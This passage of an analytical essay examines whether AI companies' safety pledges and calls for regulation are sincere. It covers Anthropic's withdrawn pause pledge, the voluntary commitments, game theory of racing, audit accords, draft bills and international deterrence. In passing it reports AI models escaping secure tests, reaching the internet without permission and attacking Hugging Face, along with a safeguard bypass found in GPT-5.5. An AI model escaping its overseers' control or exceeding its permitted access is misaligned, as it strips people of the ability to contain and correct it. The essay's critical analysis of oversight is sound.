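The first two apply only to models powerful enough to replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Every three to six months, it publishes reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes a list of safety goals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company accepts that missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but does not treat them as hard commitments.

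The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that a model no longer has to pass any gate before release. He also worried that a company with no duty to pause would stop preparing to do so. He slightly overstates the first point, since Anthropic still requires a designated officer to approve relevant releases. But an officer's approval is a much weaker check than a published condition that outsiders can hold the company to.

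### Was the promise broken or withdrawn?

Suppose Alder has promised to fit its valve by the end of the year. In October it announces that it will do so only if Brook fits one too. On 1 January Alder has no valve, but it has not missed any deadline it still recognises. Whether it broke its promise depends partly on whether the pledge allowed changes, but the residents beside the tank have lost the same protection either way.

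Anthropic's position is similar. It says its earlier policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". But it had reserved the right to revise the policy, and it announced the change. It also says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while the others continue, has not yet arisen. There is no clear case of Anthropic training a model that its pledge prohibited at the time. It is therefore more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew its main pledge than that it broke it.

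A withdrawal can still be wrong. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends promises of this kind as first drafts, which companies should try out and improve as they learn more. This is a good defence of rewriting a badly designed test, but a weaker one of dropping a promise because keeping it might let competitors get ahead. Competition was already predictable in 2023, and a promise to stop is worth very little if it lasts only until stopping would put the company at a disadvantage.

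The company had also made a similar promise with its competitors. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) does not make the promise depend on what the other organisations do.

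Anthropic now says it cannot commit unilaterally to the measures it thinks the whole industry needs to keep catastrophic risk low. That is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. But the promise lets each signatory set its own thresholds and change its approach if it publicly explains why, and Anthropic could argue that it has done this. A promise with terms this loose is hard to break, so it is a poor basis for accusing Anthropic or for Anthropic to accuse anyone else.

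### OpenAI's call for national rules

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters. Two months earlier, its models had coordinated an escape from a secure test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI did not detect this while it was happening. Models made by Anthropic and Meta had also broken out of tests and reached the internet without permission.

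Unlike Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge, OpenAI's breach was a failure to control its own systems, not a decision that a rule should stop applying to it. Nothing about the escape suggests that OpenAI would excuse in itself what it condemns in others. If anything, the breach supports its request for binding rules, because a company that has failed to police itself is credible when it says that companies need outside supervision. That does not mean OpenAI should design the supervision. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that both companies seemed to be trying to set the terms for their own safety protocols.

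Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a different criticism, that warnings about unproven future dangers are more comfortable for the companies than discussion of hacking incidents or the military use of AI. Her point is fair, but the two subjects are hard to separate in the July breach, which was both a hacking incident and a small example of the loss of control that the companies warn about.

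An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence than a speech because it requires the company to give something up. But OpenAI paused after its agents had misbehaved again, so the pause shows more about how it responds to an accident than about whether it would stop for a danger that had not yet caused harm. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that autumn and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. In his statement, reproduced in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that new rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture.

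### Scoring the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues measured how well companies had kept eight voluntary commitments. Fifteen companies made these commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations.

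The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Under the commitment on research into risks to society, for instance, they asked whether the company advances AI safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company scored 1 if its own published documents showed that the answer was yes, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports, outside analysis and anything published after 2024.

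The average score was 54 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent (25 of the 30 questions), and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that contain what a model has learned. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The average score for protecting weights was 17 per cent, and only five of the 16 companies scored above zero: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

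A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some of the 16 companies also do little or no model development, so they have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues fault the commitments themselves for being vague and including no way to check whether companies kept them.

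A high score does not prove much either. On a yes-or-no question about safety research, a company gets the same credit for one good project as for a hundred. OpenAI had the best score in the study, and 18 months after the cut-off date its models attacked Hugging Face. Both can be true because the questions measured what companies disclosed about their work and could not show whether a secure test would stay secure.

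The promise that 16 organisations made in Seoul would be even harder to score in this way. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but not easily whether it would abandon a dangerous model, because that question comes up only when a model crosses a threshold that the company chose and tested for itself.

### When does restraint pay?

Anthropic's argument for giving up its pledge is about incentives. Suppose two developers each have to choose between restraint (holding a model back until it is safe) and racing ahead. The table shows the numerical payoffs for one of them.

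| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 1 |

Both developers do best if both restrain. But a developer that restrains alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on how far it trusts its rival. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing if *p* is one half or more.

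Suppose each developer puts the chance that the other will show restraint at 40 per cent. Restraint then has an expected value of 1.6 and racing has an expected value of 1.8, so both race and get 1 each. Yet both would honestly say they would stop if the other did.

A modest penalty can stop both developers from racing. Suppose a regulator fines developers that race, and the expected fine is 0.5, for example a fine of 5 with a one-in-ten chance of being caught. Racing is now worth 0.5 + 2*p*, and restraint is worth at least as much if *p* is at least one quarter. When *p* is 40 per cent, both developers restrain, both get 4, and neither pays the fine.

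Suppose instead that racing alone earns 5 rather than 3, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market. Racing then earns 1 + 4*p*, which is 1 more than restraint earns, however much the developer trusts its rival. Restraint is the better choice only if the expected fine for racing is above 1. Game theorists call the first situation an assurance game, or stag hunt, and the second a prisoner's dilemma.

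In both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better if everyone shows restraint than if everyone races, so it has a selfish reason to ask for binding rules. A call for regulation therefore doesn't show which game the developer thinks it is in, but the developer's attitude to enforcement is more informative. In the assurance game, it wants the rule mainly as protection against its rival and would gladly keep to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would do best if the rule bound its rival and it could cheat, so it has a reason to prefer weak inspections and small fines.

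Anthropic's argument requires that stopping alone is worse than joining a race. If a developer that stopped alone got 2 instead of 0, because customers valued its caution or it avoided a disastrous accident, restraint in the first game would earn 2 + 2*p*, which always beats racing.

Anthropic says that it would be worse for the world as well as for the company, and OpenAI could say the same. In a *Financial Times* commentary, *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia writes that each believes it should develop powerful AI because its rival is flawed. They can't both be right that the world is safer with their own company in front. The table also leaves out everyone else, who may lose far more from a race than either developer.

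### "I will if you must"

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised to match this. But Murgia reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both insisted they would keep training new models.

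Three days before Amodei's essay, Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned. He wrote that his colleagues understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible. People who reason like this can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. They could also almost always find a reason to keep racing, since they can always doubt that a rival would be as responsible.

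A company's offer to restrain itself if others must do the same is easier to believe if it already takes the precautions it can sustain alone and asks for rules strict enough to change its own plans. It should also let someone else judge whether its conditions for restraint have been met. Anthropic's critics and its chief executive have argued mostly about the precautions it takes alone and the strictness of the rules it asks for.

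Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made nine charges against Anthropic. They concerned, among other things, its $500 billion of deals for computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, its abandoned pledge, and a draft federal bill. He also cited a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed hacking by Claude on a badly configured test, an explanation it later partly took back. Amodei replied in a post that Zvi reproduces. He defended the new safety policy as necessary flexibility, described the investments as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better.

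Amodei also listed things Anthropic had done for safety at its own expense. It had powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. It filters biological questions so strictly that biologists joke about it and competitors cite the strictness to sell their own products. It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.

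These are real sacrifices, and a company that cared only about its reputation could have made smaller ones. They are better evidence of commitment than a promise would be. But they also complicate Anthropic's own argument, because this kind of restraint evidently did not leave it with nothing. The company held back its best model for months and, by Amodei's account, lost much of its lead, yet it still went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Amodei could correctly answer that delaying a release is a far smaller sacrifice than stopping development, but then the delay doesn't show that Anthropic would stop development.

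### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short open letter called the MisAnthropic Statement. The letter, as quoted by The National, said Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accused the company of undercutting its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it, and concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

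At least 80 people signed at the start, and more than 1,000 had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Max Tegmark, who campaigns for slower AI development. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival company xAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop faster, also signed.

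Anthropic might question Verdon's standing to object to a race, but he could reply that he is objecting to its pretence of safety. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, describes the coalition in similar terms in Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026), saying that its members disagree about almost everything except the contradiction between Anthropic's talk of safety and its pursuit of more powerful systems. Verdon can make that complaint consistently because he never promised to slow down. Babuschkin's position is harder to defend, because xAI also made the Seoul promise and competes with Anthropic for customers.

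The statement's conclusion goes further than a charge of pretence. A company's safety depends on its models and safeguards, which the signatories did not test. The researcher Nathan Lambert, a critic of Anthropic who did not sign, thought the wording too strong. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that a spokesperson had claimed in September that Anthropic has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That could be true even if the safeguards are inadequate. Some critics may also have kept quiet. Hendrycks says organisations that agreed in private refused to sign for fear of losing funding or damaging relationships, and Anthropic's founders are major donors to AI safety work.

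The accusation about lobbying bears most directly on whether Anthropic's call for rules is sincere. The Center for AI Safety says that the company supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans, but the record is more mixed. Anthropic did not endorse a stricter California bill in 2024, though it said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it supported a weaker bill that became law, and Amodei says it had argued for a stronger version. In June 2026 he called for the government to have the power to block the release of models, which would bind Anthropic.

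Before the share sale, however, Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next and gives the company a potential advantage, as Mint reported. A company that expects a large reward for getting ahead is closer to the second game than the first. This evidence is only suggestive, because companies selling shares advertise their advantages. But if Anthropic believes what it told investors, neither a promise from OpenAI to slow down nor a small fine would be enough to make Anthropic slow down too.

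The new policy's main weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions have been met. It will delay if it has "clear evidence" of a lead or "strong evidence" that its competitors are careful, but it admits that it will often have too little evidence to judge. Outside reviewers examine Anthropic's reports on its own risks. They could also examine whether it is far enough ahead to pause, but they would need information from OpenAI and Google, which have no obvious reason to provide it.

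## Proposals for enforcing AI limits on rivals and other states

On 23 February 2026, the day before it withdrew its promise to stop, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of secretly using Claude to train their own models. It has closed accounts, shared its evidence with other companies and asked the US government for help. Companies, legislators and researchers have proposed other ways to enforce limits on AI, and in each case at least one party involved has a poor record of its own.

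| Method | Who sets the standard | Who finds a breach | Sanction | Relevant failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access bans | Each developer, in its terms of service | The same developer | Closed accounts, and possibly government penalties | Anthropic allegedly downloaded pirated books |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | Staff and auditors they choose | None | Models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped from tests |
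| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress, working from a developer's text | Evaluators the developers may pay | A court order suspending a model | Anthropic withdrew its own promise to stop |
| Draft treaty | The member states | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Trade sanctions, and force as a last resort | The United States and China are still racing |
| Sabotage | Each state for itself | Its own spies | Damage to the rival's project | The same |

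### Training on Claude's answers

Developers "distil" a model by training another one on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers. Anthropic identified the developers mostly from its own records, though other companies confirmed some of its findings.

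Critics quickly responded that Anthropic had itself taken other people's work without permission. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that in September 2025 Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training an AI on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

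The two cases are alike in that the main complaint is about how the developer got the material. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and objects to the fake accounts and the broken terms. But Anthropic has paid about $3,000 per book, which is a form of submitting to blame, even if it took a lawsuit. DeepSeek was also never entitled to invoke the authors' claim.

China's commerce ministry replied more directly in July, accusing Washington of "double standards" and claiming that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*. If they did, their conduct was not necessarily wrong in the same way, because many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and DeepSeek's licence for its R1 model expressly allows distillation.

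Anthropic says its purpose is safety, because distilled copies of Claude are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using it to build weapons. It may be right about the copies, but its terms of service are a poor way to deal with the danger. They forbid a careful American start-up from distilling Claude but do nothing about a Chinese developer that builds a dangerous model from scratch. A safety rule would apply to any dangerous model, however its developer trained it.

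Dario Amodei calls for mandatory tests of all models before release and denies lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors, according to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. In his reply to Nathan Calvin, which Zvi reproduces, Amodei adds that distillation is not a major commercial threat to Anthropic. That is a little hard to believe now, because anonymous sources told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model and had slowed Moonshot, as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports. Moonshot had also begun distilling models made by Google and Meta, so the safeguards partly shifted distillation to other companies' models.

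Closing an account needs little justification because it only withdraws a service Anthropic was providing, much as Alder might stop lending Brook its firefighters. Government penalties need far more justification. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) points out that distillation is not illegal, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has threatened sanctions only where it amounts to theft of intellectual property. Someone other than Anthropic should decide when it does. A rule that took effect on 19 November is much less targeted, because it restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in large data centres abroad whether or not they have distilled any models.

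American developers also want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against distillation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes requiring any company that uses the exemption to release capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent tests. That would give the public something in return for letting competitors act together, though the condition would be odd for Anthropic, which thinks open models are harder to make safe.

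### Auditors the companies choose

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord is one page long and asks each company for four things:

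- controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports.

The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies will develop the standards themselves at regular meetings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, so a company that failed its audit would face no penalty under it.

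The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies met with the task force on 3 December. The White House said afterwards that they would form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also promised minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to tell what the auditor was allowed to see. The White House announced no date for publishing any results.

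Amodei and Sam Altman had already promised more than this when they agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through its training and see late changes to its safeguards. A case from earlier in 2026 suggests why this matters. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim described the result as a company "grading its own homework".

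An embedded evaluator might have tested the fix but could not have stopped the release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, criticized an earlier government plan, arguing that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. She also doubted that a review could be independent if the companies under review had helped design it.

The evaluators build no competing models, so a company can't accuse them of the same violations. This was also true of INPO's permanent staff. But INPO could embarrass a bad nuclear operator in front of its peers, and a regulator that could close plants backed it. Nothing announced under the accord provides either kind of pressure. The companies could create the peer pressure without a new law by showing each auditor's findings to all six chief executives.

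### Anthropic writes a bill

In October the news site Politico obtained a bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

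The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the bill would override state rules on disclosing risks, outside audits and reporting incidents. California has such rules in a law that Anthropic supported in 2025.

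Anthropic has an interest in who can stop its models. In June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced ones for nearly three weeks. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* concludes that the company worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. Zvi also quotes Calvin, who thinks the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. State courts would lose much of their power to stop one, and the federal judge would be required to consider the harm a suspension does to the developer, but not required to consider the danger of leaving the model running.

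Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed AI incident has come near the threshold. The test concerns what a model might do next, so this doesn't quite show that the threshold is too high. After the attack on Hugging Face, a judge might have decided that the same models could do far worse, but the government would also have had to show that the danger was imminent.

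People who want weaker rules suspect the developers too. A draft executive order from November 2025, published in Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption*, blamed state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". On this view, developers exaggerate the danger to get rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. Anthropic's bill doesn't fit that suspicion very well, because the framework it is based on, according to Baker Botts, covers only companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research. The suspicion that Anthropic went easy on itself is more plausible.

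Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable". He thought it had better rules on auditors' access to information than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill, but weaker powers to make new rules and shut down models. He added that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit those powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly. Anthropic has a selfish reason to make that argument, but it also has evidence, since the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February.

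Anthropic's interest is mainly a reason to look hardest at the parts of its bill that benefit the company. Anthropic could lose a great deal if regulators had the power to halt a developer's internal use of a model, so self-interest is unlikely to explain that provision. Overriding state law would save the company money and trouble, but that doesn't show the idea is wrong, and two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, also put it in the FRONTIER Act. However, Anthropic said in June that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". Bullock considers Anthropic's bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, so by its own standard the company was asking for too much.

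Bullock also points out that the bill would not require evaluators to have a government licence, so they might compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The government could prevent this by assigning evaluators and paying them from a fee charged to all developers.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered critics of the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He promised to rewrite the part on state law and said Anthropic was still working out how to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. He defended the judge's role as a protection against abuse and said the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion came from California law.

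His last point is weaker than it sounds. California uses those numbers to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and report on. Limiting paperwork to very large risks makes sense, but that does not mean a government should have to wait for a risk that large before it can stop a model.

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law in June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI has the same conflict of interest as Anthropic, but anyone could read its plan, while the public saw Anthropic's bill only because someone leaked it. Companies that published their drafts would still have a conflict of interest, but critics could find the parts that favor the company before Congress votes on them.

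### A treaty with force behind it

American law can't stop a project in another country. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed in 2023. Anyone who owns more than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them.

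Under the proposal, the United States and China would probably lead the coalition. Members would deny chips to countries that stayed outside. They would normally respond to a dangerous project with trade sanctions, frozen assets or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or if there was no time, a member could sabotage the project or destroy its hardware, whether or not the country responsible had joined.

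The draft treaty's best answer to the charge of hypocrisy is that a state still racing to develop AI could not enforce the treaty without being a legitimate target itself. Members would have to stop first and open their own data centres to inspection. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft sets the same limit for everyone.

The limit would probably favour whoever was ahead when it took effect. If the United States kept the models it had already trained, China could not lawfully train equivalents. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes the risks seriously but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. A freeze that preserved an American lead would seem to rest on that premise. The members could reduce that advantage by sharing the older models or retiring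 them.

Countries that never joined a treaty have a stronger complaint against its enforcement, because it does not bind them without their agreement, and fair play gives the members little claim on a state that has accepted nothing from them. The members would have to justify enforcement by the danger to their own people. That danger could justify refusing to sell chips, but bombing a data centre would be much harder to justify. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. The United States and China could vote to authorise force against other countries while vetoing its use against themselves.

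MIRI's researchers reply that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so no country can treat building one as a private matter. If they are right about the danger, the argument is strong, and it would apply equally to the coalition's own projects. They also accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### Sabotage between racing states

Dan Hendrycks, who later helped to organise the MisAnthropic Statement, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI development at Meta. They argue that if one state tries to dominate the world with AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and covert interference, then move to cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on the data centres. Each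 state would know this and hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

They don't expect the states involved to have stopped racing, and they advise the United States to stay competitive in chips and military technology. They answer the charge of hypocrisy, in effect, by saying that no state claims to be better than another, because each can threaten the other in the same way. That answers the complaint about standing fairly well, but it doesn't give either state a right to attack. A countermeasure must respond to an unlawful act and may not involve force, and no international law forbids a state from building a superintelligence.

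A racing state would also benefit from the sabotage, as Carl benefited from fining Dana. If the United States wrecked a Chinese project and then crossed the same line, it would have removed a competitor and left everyone else in much the same danger. Sabotage could protect people only if the attacker held back too. The threat of retaliatory sabotage is supposed to ensure that it does, but this threat would no longer deter a state that had made its own data centres much harder to attack.

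Critics have concentrated on whether states could tell when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that states may misjudge how close a rival is. For example, if one large project in 20 were dangerously advanced, and spies identified 80 per cent of the dangerous ones but also raised the alarm over 10 per cent of the others, they would raise four correct alarms and nine or ten false ones among 100 projects. If a state acted on every alarm, about 70 per cent of its attacks would hit projects that were not dangerous.

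David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, argued that deterrence would need clearer red lines, which states could see a rival cross while there was still time to act. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), which compares deterrence with the alternatives. That comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a treaty would be easy, but states that fear false alarms could still reduce them by letting each other's inspectors in.

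Inspection would also give other countries some reason to believe that a threat of sabotage was about safety. The United States would struggle to persuade them of that at present, because Hatheway reports that its official aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and destroying a Chinese data centre would serve that aim whether or not it made anyone safer.
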